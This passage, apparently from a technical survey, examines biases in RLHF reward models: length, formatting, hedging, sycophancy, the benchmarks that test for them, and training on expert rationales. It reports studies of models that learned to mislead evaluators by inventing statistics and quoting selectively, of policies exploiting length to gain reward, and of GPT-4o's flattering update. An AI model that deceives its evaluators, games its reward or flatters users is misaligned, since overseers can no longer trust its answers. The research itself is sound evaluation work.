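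The experiment compared judgements about errors, whereas a reward model usually learns from overall preferences. A separate group of crowdworkers gave each answer an overall score, and those scores correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68. In a related analysis of such scores, factual errors lowered them much less than refusals did. Experts who notice more errors might still give them little weight when choosing the better answer, so a developer needs to repeat the overall judgement as well as the fact-checking. Hosking and colleagues did not repeat the overall judgement or train a reward model on either set of labels.

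### Judging answers from a trained policy

The check measures how well judges do on the answers in the dataset. After training, the policy writes different answers, and the judges may do worse on those. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this on two tasks with known solutions. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could run it and write their own tests.

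Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the question task, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programming task. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Where the model was wrong both before and after training, evaluators became much more likely to accept its answer. For programs, the acceptance rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the rise was not due to less effort.

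The two reward models for the question task allow a limited comparison between quick and patient verdicts. One learned from Chatbot Arena votes, and the other from people who had judged answers and arguments without a time limit. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by almost the same amount in both cases, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the votes and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the untimed judgements. The evaluators' overall error rate in the untimed case reached 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

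Removing the time limit therefore did not protect the reward model from a persuasive policy. This is weak evidence against expensive verdicts in general, because the two datasets also differed in their tasks and judges, and a patient reader is not necessarily an expert. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so a sufficiently accurate reward did help. (For programs, the original reward was simply whether the code passed two easy tests, so that result does not concern a learned reward model.)

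The trained model misled evaluators by inventing statistics, quoting selectively and making more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Counting words and bold text would not reveal any of this. A developer should therefore repeat the check on answers from the trained policy and give the judges who re-evaluate the sample enough time to look up the quotations.

### User feedback in the GPT-4o update

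OpenAI met a similar problem with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and believed that the changes in the update had together weakened the primary reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

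OpenAI called this an early assessment, and several changes went into the update at once, so the case does not show how much the ratings contributed. The company still considered the ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. In its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

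Before the release, OpenAI had evidence similar to that from the third step of the check. A small group of users tried the new model and liked it, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to expose the model's preference for agreement, because the users rating it shared that preference. None of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. To apply the check here, a developer would record whether each answer agrees with the user, then compare how strongly agreement predicts users' ratings and experts' ratings of the same answers.

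### Finding features that nobody listed

The check depends on a list of features, and few developers would have thought to include goblins. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for features. A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A second model checks that the code matches its description. The program then runs every pattern on the labelled data and keeps those that predict a label.

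With 95 candidate patterns, about five would pass a 5% significance test by chance. UNMASK therefore corrects for the number of tests and requires each association to appear again in data the first round did not use. A full run on one dataset, including later steps that edit the examples, cost under $10 in model fees.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the search to RewardBench 2, a benchmark of better and worse answers for testing reward models. They searched each of its six parts separately:

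- In the part called Focus, 82% of answers over 300 words were rejected ones. The odds ratio of 6.39 implies a figure of about 42% for shorter answers.
- In Math, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" was a sign of the chosen answer, with an odds ratio of 22.7.
- In Factuality, so were section headers, with an odds ratio of 2.83.
- In Precise IF, which tests instruction following, none of the 95 candidates passed.

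These results describe the labels, since Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search on the benchmark without testing any reward model. They call the results a rediscovery of known reward-model biases, but in Focus long answers tend to lose, which is the opposite of the usual length bias. The search found nothing for Precise IF. The labels there may have no surface pattern, or they may have one that a line of code cannot express, such as an invented statistic in a persuasive argument.

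Automatic discovery also flags features that are part of an answer's substance. The strongest association was in the Safety part, where refusing a request that involved personal information predicted the chosen answer with an odds ratio of 161. Refusing is presumably right in many of those cases. An apologetic tone also predicted the chosen answer there, with an odds ratio of 25.5, though an answer can refuse without apologising. A developer who removed both features would teach the reward model to ignore whether an answer refuses.

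A test on film reviews showed the same thing. Words such as "excellent" predicted positive labels, but they are part of the opinion that the label records. Ravuru and Srivastava rewrote reviews to remove the flagged words while keeping the opinion, and a trained classifier's predictions hardly changed. When they tried to correct the classifier for these words anyway, most methods did not consistently improve its results on other reviews.

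Researchers used the same kind of edit to find out which correlations models had learned from a dataset of sentence pairs. Of ten surface features that predicted the labels, the language model BERT relied on nine, while RoBERTa, a later model trained on the same labels, relied on six. Even with a complete list of the correlations in the labels, a developer would not know which ones a particular reward model will use.

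## Testing what a trained reward model relies on

By 2023, researchers had noticed that language models usually wrote longer answers after RLHF. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from the extra length in *A Long Way To Go*. They trained LLaMA-7B, a small language model, on three tasks, each with its own reward model. People gave the verdicts for WebGPT, a set of open-ended questions, and the verdicts for Stack, a set of technical questions, came from votes on StackExchange. For RLCD, a set of conversations, a language model wrote both answers, and the one counted as worse was chosen by the instructions the model had been given, such as to be unhelpful.

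Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and compared the average scores within each bin. A rise within a bin would reflect improvement in answers of similar length. The rest of the overall gain in score came from the policy moving to longer answers, which the reward model scored higher.

| Task | Average tokens before training | Average tokens after training | Share of the reward gain due to length |
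|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 98% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 47% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 73% |

With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the shares were 85%, 44% and 81%. Stack's share may be lower because its answers were already close to the maximum length, so the policy had little room to lengthen them.

They then dropped the reward models and rewarded the policy only for coming close to a target length. Simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three tasks. For the policies trained on the real reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. On WebGPT, the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the other policy's.

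This does not mean that the annotators were wrong. Singhal and colleagues point out that the longer answers were often more informative, although they also suspect that models like GPT-4 favour length. But a developer who looked only at the win rates could not have told a reward model that recognises good answers from a formula that counts tokens. The developer has to test the reward model itself, and there are three common ways to do so:

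- correlate its scores with a feature such as length
- edit one feature of an answer and see whether the score changes
- make it choose between a plain correct answer and a polished wrong one.

### Correlating scores with a feature

The first test takes the least work, since it needs only a set of answers, their scores and a way to measure the feature. But the result depends on whether the developer pools answers to different prompts or compares answers to the same prompt.

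Suppose a reward model gives a 50-word answer to one question a score of 1.5 and a 100-word answer 1.0. For another question, it gives a 400-word answer 3.5 and a 450-word answer 3.0. The correlation between score and length across all four answers is 0.93, but the shorter answer to each question scores higher. A policy's outputs don't affect which prompts it is given, so training on this reward model would push it towards shorter answers, and best-of-N would select them.

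The pooled correlation also depends on differences between prompts that the Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain, such as a constant added to every score for the second question.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a similar gap in five real reward models. They scored 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. The correlation between score and length averaged 0.32 in absolute value when answers were pooled across prompts, but only 0.10 within prompts. For one of the models, AllenAI-Llama-8B, the pooled correlation was +0.37 on RewardBench 2, but the average correlation within AlpacaEval prompts was −0.06. These two figures come from different answers, so pooling may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who saw only the pooled figure might add a length penalty to a model that already scored longer answers to the same prompt slightly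 lower.

A correlation within prompts also has a weakness, because it does not separate length from quality, as the earlier worked example showed. It also requires answers that vary in the feature, so it could not have detected a preference for goblins before the policy began to mention them.

### Changing one feature at a time

Counterfactual pairs address both problems. Markdown, the markup for bold text, lists and headings, is easy to strip from an answer without changing a word. To change other features, a language model has to rewrite the answer, and the model may also fix a clumsy sentence or drop a detail. If the developer compared the rewritten answer with the original, the difference in score would reflect all of these changes.

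Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reduced this problem by rewriting each answer twice. They asked GPT-4o to exaggerate a feature in an answer, then to remove that feature from the result. Because GPT-4o wrote both versions in the pair, any other changes it tends to make should affect them about equally.

They studied five features, using 100 queries for each: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreement with the user) and vagueness. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated queries that express an opinion, such as a complaint that modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, which call for specific answers.

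For each pair, three people chose the better version, and the majority decided. Let $\Delta_i$ be the reward model's score for the exaggerated version of pair $i$ minus its score for the other version. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most people preferred the exaggerated version and 0 otherwise. The two measures are then

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|,$$

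where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model chose the exaggerated version, and miscalibration is the share in which its choice differed from the majority's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the same dataset, and three general language models acting as judges. They report that models chose the exaggerated version in over 60% of cases, and that they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. The averages for the four reward models varied widely between features:

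| Feature | Reward models chose the exaggerated version | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |

A high skew is not always a fault, since people favored the structured versions as much as the reward models did. Conversely, the reward models chose jargon less than half the time, but still more than twice as often as people did.

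Miscalibration is harder to interpret because it includes random disagreement. If a model and a group of people each chose the agreeable version in half the pairs, independently of each other, miscalibration would be 50% even though they were equally sycophantic. Random disagreement may explain much of the 40.6% miscalibration that the researchers measured for sycophancy, where the reward models' skew was close to people's.

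The human verdicts were also noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted a unanimous vote as full agreement and a split of two to one as two thirds. On this measure, agreement was 71.9% for the length pairs and 74.1% for the sycophancy pairs. Three people voting at random would average 75%. The difference in skew is more reliable, since people chose the longer answer 33.7% of the time, and random votes would have pulled that figure towards 50%. For the vagueness pairs, the three annotators were the researchers, and their agreement was 85.7%.

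The edits do not always leave the substance alone either. In the paper's example for length, the short answer says that regular exercise helps the heart and reduces stress. The long one adds a recommended duration of 30 minutes a day and a claim about the hormone cortisol. A reader might reasonably prefer it. The vague versions lose information by design, so a reward model that prefers them is failing to notice missing substance as well as responding to style. (The instruction printed for removing structure asks for the removal of agreeable language instead. This is probably a copying mistake, but if GPT-4o received it, the structure pairs did not isolate structure.)

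A developer can instead edit only the worse answer in a pair and check whether the reward model still ranks it lower. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added a few polite phrases to the rejected answers in a test set. The accuracy of Skywork-Reward, a widely used reward model, fell from 65.5% to 61.0%.

All of these tests require someone to name the feature first. *reWordBench* depends less on naming features in advance. It transforms the inputs in ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing. State-of-the-art reward models lost substantial accuracy on the transformed inputs, and some fell well below chance. Such a drop shows that a model relies on something other than meaning, but the developer still has to find out what.

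### Whether the learner or the label adds the bias

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how well the difference in a feature predicted each choice. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people's choices and +0.36 for those of a strong reward model. This suggests that the reward model learned in training to favor the exaggerated features, which people slightly disliked.

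But the people who judged these pairs had not labelled the model's training data. To find out what the training process added to the preferences in the labels, one has to compare the model with its own training labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of those labels, and the answer differs between features.

When only one of two answers in the training data was structured, it had the preferred label 65.5% of the time. The reward models scored the structured answer higher in 89.5% of the counterfactual pairs, and the new annotators chose it about as often in the same pairs. The increase need not mean that the models amplified the preference in their training data, because people also favour structure more strongly when it is the main difference between two answers.

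The training labels favoured the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time, the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time, and the new annotators chose it 20.9% of the time. The models were fairly close to their labels, while the new annotators differed from both. The labels may have come from judges who minded jargon less, or from pairs in which the answer with jargon was better in other ways.

Length and vagueness provide better evidence that the learner adds bias. Each feature's correlation with the training labels was about the same as its correlation with the new annotators' judgments, but the reward models favoured the longer or vaguer version in about 60% of pairs. A noisy estimate of quality could produce this result, as in the earlier worked example.

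Singhal and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They measured how often the labels favoured the longer answer and how strongly the trained reward model's scores correlated with length among eight answers to the same prompt.

| Task | Longer answer won in the labels | Correlation of score and length | Correlation after balancing the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
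| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The labels for WebGPT favoured length least, but its reward model's scores correlated most strongly with length. If scores and lengths follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.72 means that the longer of two answers scores higher about 76% of the time, whereas it won 55.7% of the time in the labels. During training, the reward models were most confident on pairs where the longer answer had won. In most of the pairs they confidently got wrong, the shorter answer had won.

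For the last column, Singhal and colleagues removed training pairs until longer answers won as often as shorter ones. In WebGPT and Stack, this removed the positive correlation, so the reward model had needed some imbalance in the labels to learn it. The WebGPT model's accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which suggests that it had learned little besides length. In RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, perhaps because the reward model had learned other features common in longer answers, such as a thorough tone.

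The learner can therefore strengthen a slight preference in the labels, and sometimes seems to add one the labels lack. But the average figures of −0.12 and +0.36 do not measure how much of the bias arises this way. They come from different judges and from edited answers, and at least for structure and jargon there are explanations that do not involve the learner.

A bias can also come mainly from the labels, especially when a language model supplies them. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three language models as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The models chose the agreeable version in roughly 75–85% of the pairs, while people chose it in about half. A reward model that accurately reproduced such a judge's verdicts would be sycophantic.

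### Setting style against correctness

The third test measures whether a preference for style is strong enough to make the reward model choose a wrong answer. Liu et al. (2025), in *RM-Bench*, built a benchmark for this purpose. As *AdaJudge* (2026), a paper on reward modelling, describes it, the benchmark has about 1,330 prompts from chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each comes with three good and three bad answers. In both groups, one answer is concise, one is detailed plain text and one is detailed text with Markdown. Comparing each good answer with each bad one gives nine comparisons of three kinds:

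| Style of the good answer | Bad answer concise | Bad answer detailed | Bad answer detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model that scored only style would get every Easy comparison right and every Hard one wrong, while one that ignored style would do equally well on all three difficulty levels. Liu et al. tested nearly 40 reward models and found that state-of-the-art ones averaged 46.6% accuracy when style favored the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing. They also found that benchmark scores correlate strongly with the performance of policies trained on the reward models.

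The 46.6% is no longer the best result. The repository for THU-KEG's *RM-Bench*, which holds the benchmark's data, later added a baseline called DPSK-R1 (presumably the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1) that reaches 80.2% on the Hard comparisons and 85.3% overall. Some widely used reward models still do badly, though, as Sun and colleagues found when they tested six built on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
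|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM | 83.9% | 73.7% | 53.7% | 70.5% |
| AllenAI, from the base model | 85.5% | 73.3% | 51.0% | 69.9% |
| QRM | 87.8% | 73.4% | 47.5% | 69.5% |
| Skywork-Reward | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% | 70.3% |
| AllenAI, from the instruction-tuned model | 90.7% | 75.8% | 43.8% | 70.1% |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% | 66.5% |

The six models score within 2.5 percentage points of one another on the Normal comparisons, where both answers have the same style. On the Hard ones, they range from 33.9% to 53.7%, and the model that does best on the Normal comparisons is second worst. The averages show little of this variation, because a model that favours elaborate answers makes up on the Easy comparisons much of what it loses on the Hard ones.

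The gap between a reward model's Easy and Hard scores is more informative than its Hard score alone, because a model that barely notices errors will get many Hard comparisons wrong even if its preference for style is weak. The gap ranges from 30 points for URM to 58 for Tulu 3.

RM-Bench changes detail and Markdown in fixed combinations, so it doesn't directly measure a preference for length alone. It has no separate measure for hedging, flattery or any other feature outside its three styles. Its answers are also fixed, so a reward model may do well on them and still fail on the answers a policy writes after being trained with that reward model.

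### Five reward models compared

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for the same set of biases. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and share a training pipeline, but they started from different language models: Llama with 8 billion parameters, Qwen with 8 billion and Qwen with 0.6 billion. The fourth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, is the instruction-tuned AllenAI model from the previous table. The fifth is an older model from 2023 built on DeBERTa, a smaller kind of language model.

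| Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agreement with a user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4% | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4% | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8% | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
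| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8% | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| DeBERTa | 26.4% | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |

For the length test, Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For each problem, they took a correct solution and an incorrect one, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively, and had a language model expand the correct one to about 477 words. The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but when the correct solution was longer, the model scored it higher 83.7% of the time. The other four models became less accurate, by 7.5 to 25 points.

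Developers trained these newer models on data selected to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can introduce the opposite bias. Part of the drop could also come from errors the language model may have introduced when expanding the solutions. Fein and colleagues checked that the short solutions were correct but do not mention checking the expanded ones.

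AllenAI-Llama-8B had the largest drop, of 25 points. Yet on RM-Bench it strongly favoured elaborate answers, scoring 90.7% on Easy comparisons and 43.8% on Hard ones. It may penalise padding in mathematical solutions but reward detail and Markdown. The direction of its "length bias" differs between the two tests, so a developer who ran only one would misjudge how the model scores the other kind of answer.

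Fein and colleagues tested hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to short answers from four question sets. They consider it reasonable for a reward model to prefer a direct correct answer to a hedged one, but it should still rank the hedged correct answer above a wrong one. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points (printed as 22.6% in the paper's main text). On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B chose the hedged correct answer over a direct wrong answer only 26.5% of the time. The DeBERTa model's accuracy fell the least, but it had little room to fall because it was only about 50% without hedging.

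The reward models should also score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged than when it is stated directly, but they usually did the opposite. AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong answers, where it preferred the hedged version 62.6% of the time. On mathematics, it did so only 5.6% of the time, so even a single model can be biased in opposite directions on different subjects.

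To test for agreement with the user, the researchers added an answer suggested by the user to each question. They kept only questions for which the reward model gave the correct answer the highest score without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models gave it the highest score in 24% to 63% of cases. Some of this may be instability, because any change to a prompt can affect the scores. Even when the user suggested the correct answer, Skywork-Llama-8B no longer gave it the highest score in 10.7% of cases.

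The position of the correct answer in a list also affected accuracy. Fein and colleagues listed the options in the question and moved the correct one around. When the options were written out as a sentence, the DeBERTa model was more accurate if the correct option came last, while the others were generally more accurate if it came first. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the difference between first and last was 24.3 points on mathematics and zero on BigBench, a collection of varied tasks. Reward models seldom have to score multiple-choice answers, but a user might well ask a chatbot to choose between listed options.

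The last bias concerns familiar writing styles. The researchers took 4,800 answers from 24 language models and measured how likely each answer was under one of ten other models, relative to the other nine. An answer that is unusually likely under a Qwen model, for example, resembles that model's own output. They then correlated this measure with the reward.

The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but some were much larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. For the style of Llama-2-7B-chat, the correlation was −0.21 with Skywork-Llama-8B's scores and +0.16 with the DeBERTa model's. Reward models did not necessarily give higher scores to the style of the language model they were built on. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B was built on Qwen3-0.6B, but its scores had a correlation of −0.05 with that model's style.

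This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the other biases because it is a correlation pooled over prompts. Answers that resemble Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's may score higher because they are better, or because they are more common on prompts where every answer scores well. Counterfactual pairs would help, but it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its content.

### Measuring each model separately

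The three Skywork models share a training pipeline, but their agreement with wrong suggestions ranges from 24% to 43%, and the accuracy they lose on verbose answers ranges from 7.5 to 13.9 points. The language model at the start of training therefore affects which biases the reward model ends up with. This matters for anyone who hopes to fix the problem through the labels, because a developer cannot infer a reward model's biases from its training data or from a related model.

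Developers still need to measure a reward model's biases even if it ranks high on a leaderboard. Skywork-Llama-8B led RewardBench 2 when Fein and colleagues wrote their paper, but hedging reduced its accuracy more than that of any other model except the smallest Skywork one. Both they and Bharadwaj and colleagues propose corrections, but a developer needs to know the direction of the bias to choose one sensibly. A length penalty might help the DeBERTa model, but it would make AllenAI-Llama-8B even more likely to reject a correct but wordy solution.

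The measurements also need enough pairs. If a reward model chooses the longer version in 60 of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so the model may have no preference. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points takes nearly 400 pairs. Scoring them takes very little compute, and a language model can write them, though someone should read a sample to check that both versions in each pair have the same substance.

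Human verdicts on the pairs are the expensive part of the test. A developer who distils expert reviews should ask the same experts to judge some of the counterfactual pairs, since new annotators may have different tastes, as seems to have happened with jargon. If the experts have no preference between the two versions but the reward model scores one higher, using more careful experts is unlikely to remove the difference in scores.

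## Recording the reasons as well as the verdict

More careful verdicts cannot easily remove a bias that the reward model adds on its own, but experts can also record why they preferred an answer. In the word-counter example, training on the verdict alone could not favour a reward model that recognises errors over one that relies on surface features. If the reviewer had added that the rejected answer divided by the wrong total, the label would have identified the error. Writing down an error takes little extra effort once the expert has found it.

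A developer can use such reasons, also known as a rationale, in three ways:

- require reviewers to write them, but keep only the verdict
- train the reward model on them
- give the reward model a written critique of each answer it scores.

### Asking for reasons and keeping only the verdict

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier work on annotation to argue in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that having to give reasons may make people judge more carefully. The evidence is weaker for language models that act as judges. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve models judge 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on five criteria, including truthfulness and overall quality, and compared the models' verdicts with people's.

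When models judged all five criteria at once, asking for reasons before the verdict raised their agreement with people by an average of 1.4 points of macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to the verdicts A, B and tie. That gain came entirely from three weak models, which produced a readable verdict more often when they had to explain it, and six of the other nine models did worse. When models judged each criterion separately, asking for reasons lowered agreement by 1.5 points.

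Even if recording reasons makes the verdicts more accurate, a developer who discards the reasons still has labels that don't show which features the reviewer used.

### Supplying a critique when the answer is scored

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) is an early example of training language models to write critiques, in this case to help people judge answers. The paper reports that people found these critiques helpful more often than those written by InstructGPT models, but much less often than those written by other people.

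Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, instead gave the reward model a critique of each answer, written by a language model. The reward model learned from 5,000 human preference pairs to score the answer and critique together. The table shows the reward model's accuracy on the reasoning questions in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

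| Starting model | No critiques | Critiques by a small Llama 2 model | Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, base | 54.5% | 43.1% | 75.0% |
| Command-35B, base | 71.8% | 73.9% | 85.3% |
| Command R-35B, further trained | 90.3% | 74.5% | 87.1% |

Ye and colleagues estimate that one high-quality critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs. But weak critiques made the smallest reward model worse, and even GPT-4 Turbo's critiques slightly lowered the accuracy of the strongest model.

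A good critique can reduce the noise in the reward model's estimate of quality. In the earlier example with a perfect judge, reducing the noise variance from 1 to 0.25 would lower the weight on length from 0.217 to 0.092. But the developer needs a new critique for every answer the policy writes, and the critic's biases can affect the score.

### Why right verdicts can have wrong reasons

The remaining option, training on the reasons, suits a generative reward model that compares two answers. Developers usually train such a model by reinforcement learning. It writes several judgements of the same pair, and each earns a reward $R_i$ of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. With $\bar R$ and $\sigma$ as the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, the advantage of judgement $i$ is

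$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes every word in a judgement more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A judgement that picks the right answer because that answer has bullet points is therefore reinforced as much as one that finds the error.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, explain why a correct answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning in judging than in mathematics. Invalid reasoning rarely leads to the right number, but a judge choosing between two verdicts can guess correctly half the time. If a model finds the decisive fault in half of all pairs and guesses on the rest, it is right 75% of the time, and a third of its right verdicts are guesses.

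The researchers tested models on HelpSteer3, a collection of answer pairs that experts compared and commented on. They counted a model's critique as flawed if it did not match the human one closely enough. By that standard, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a small specialised reward model's.

### Comparing a model's reasons with the experts' reasons

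*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* turns this comparison into a more detailed measure called rationale consistency. Wang and colleagues, working with the Qwen team at Alibaba, sampled 1,000 HelpSteer3 cases from general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. They then had GPT-5 split the experts' comments on each case into separate points, with instructions to keep specific faults backed by evidence, merge duplicates, and drop vague or conflicting remarks.

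In one case, a user insisted that a man called Geoffrey Hurd had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The resulting checklist included the experts' complaint that one answer gave no source for a remark it attributed to Geoffrey Howe, but left out a general comment that the other answer was less subjective. The researchers kept cases with three to seven checklist points, and the average was 4.4.

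The model under test lists five reasons and gives its verdict. A second language model then assigns a score $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for how fully the model's reason $j$ covers the experts' point $i$. If case $k$ has $n_k$ expert points, then

$$S_k = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{n_k}.$$

Here $\pi$ is a one-to-one matching, so each reason can count towards only one expert point. Without this rule, one broad complaint could earn credit for several specific faults.

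Wang and colleagues illustrate the measure with two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini. A user asked for advertisements for something called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and a "count limit" of 100. The experts preferred answer B and made four points:

- Answer A never mentions the name Tips.
- Answer A uses hashtags, which are out of place in the advertisements.
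- Answer A exceeds 100 characters.
- Answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Both models chose B. o3's reasons covered three of the four points (the missing name, the broken limit and the missing idea), so it scored 75%. o3-mini's reasons were B's emoji, its clear labels and its heading, which described the advertisements as under 100 characters, and it scored 0%.

B's advertisements were within the limit, but o3-mini relied on the heading instead of checking their length. If a reward model judged this way, a policy could get a higher score by writing the same heading above advertisements that are too long.

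Across the full set of cases, o3 and o3-mini had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4. A valid reason gets no credit if no expert wrote it down, so these low scores do not mean that most of the models' reasons were wrong.

### Rewarding the verdict and the reasons together

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models with a reward that multiplies two parts:

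$$R_{\text{final}} = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}.$$

The outcome part is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. The rationale part is average precision, a measure from search engines that gives more credit when the matching items come early in the list:

$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k.$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of expert points, $m_k$ is 1 if the model's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match.

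Suppose the experts gave four reasons and a model lists three, of which the first and third match the experts'. The rationale part of the reward is $(1 + 2/3)/4 \approx 0.42$. If the model lists both matching reasons first, this part rises to 0.5. A right verdict with no matching reasons gets no reward, whereas verdict-only training would give it full reward.

The researchers also tried rewarding the reasons alone. The model then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, because the reward did not depend on the verdict.

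### How training changed the reasons

Wang and colleagues trained one copy of each model on verdicts alone and another with the product reward, keeping the rest of the procedure the same.

| Measure | Before training | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Rationale consistency on creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
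| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Verdict-only training made the stated reasons worse. The verdict-only copy cited less evidence and made more general claims, such as that one answer was more detailed. It also gave more reasons about only format, length or tone. The two copies earned almost the same reward for their verdicts throughout training, so a developer who tracked only verdict accuracy would have missed the difference.

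The drop in one-sided praise to 0.05% is less impressive than it looks, because the checklists contain only faults. Praise rarely matches anything on them, so the training discourages it directly. This does not explain the rise to 62.0% under verdict-only training, which did not use the checklists.

The creative-writing test used 207 cases from outside the training data, with comments from different annotators. The product reward raised rationale consistency on these cases by only 0.014 over the starting model, which could be chance, compared with 0.121 on HelpSteer3. Its clearer benefit was avoiding the decline seen in the copy trained only on verdicts, which fell to 0.168. Learning to give the experts' reasons on one kind of task may therefore do little to improve the reasons given on another.

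Verdicts also became more accurate. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult knowledge and reasoning comparisons, the smaller of two models improved from 70.0% accuracy with verdict-only training to 79.1%, and the larger from 75.7% to 82.0%. On RM-Bench, the smaller model improved from 83.6% to 86.7% and the larger from 84.9% to 87.1%. These averages combine the Easy and Hard comparisons, so they don't show whether the models relied less on style or became better at finding errors.

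### Evidence from two other methods
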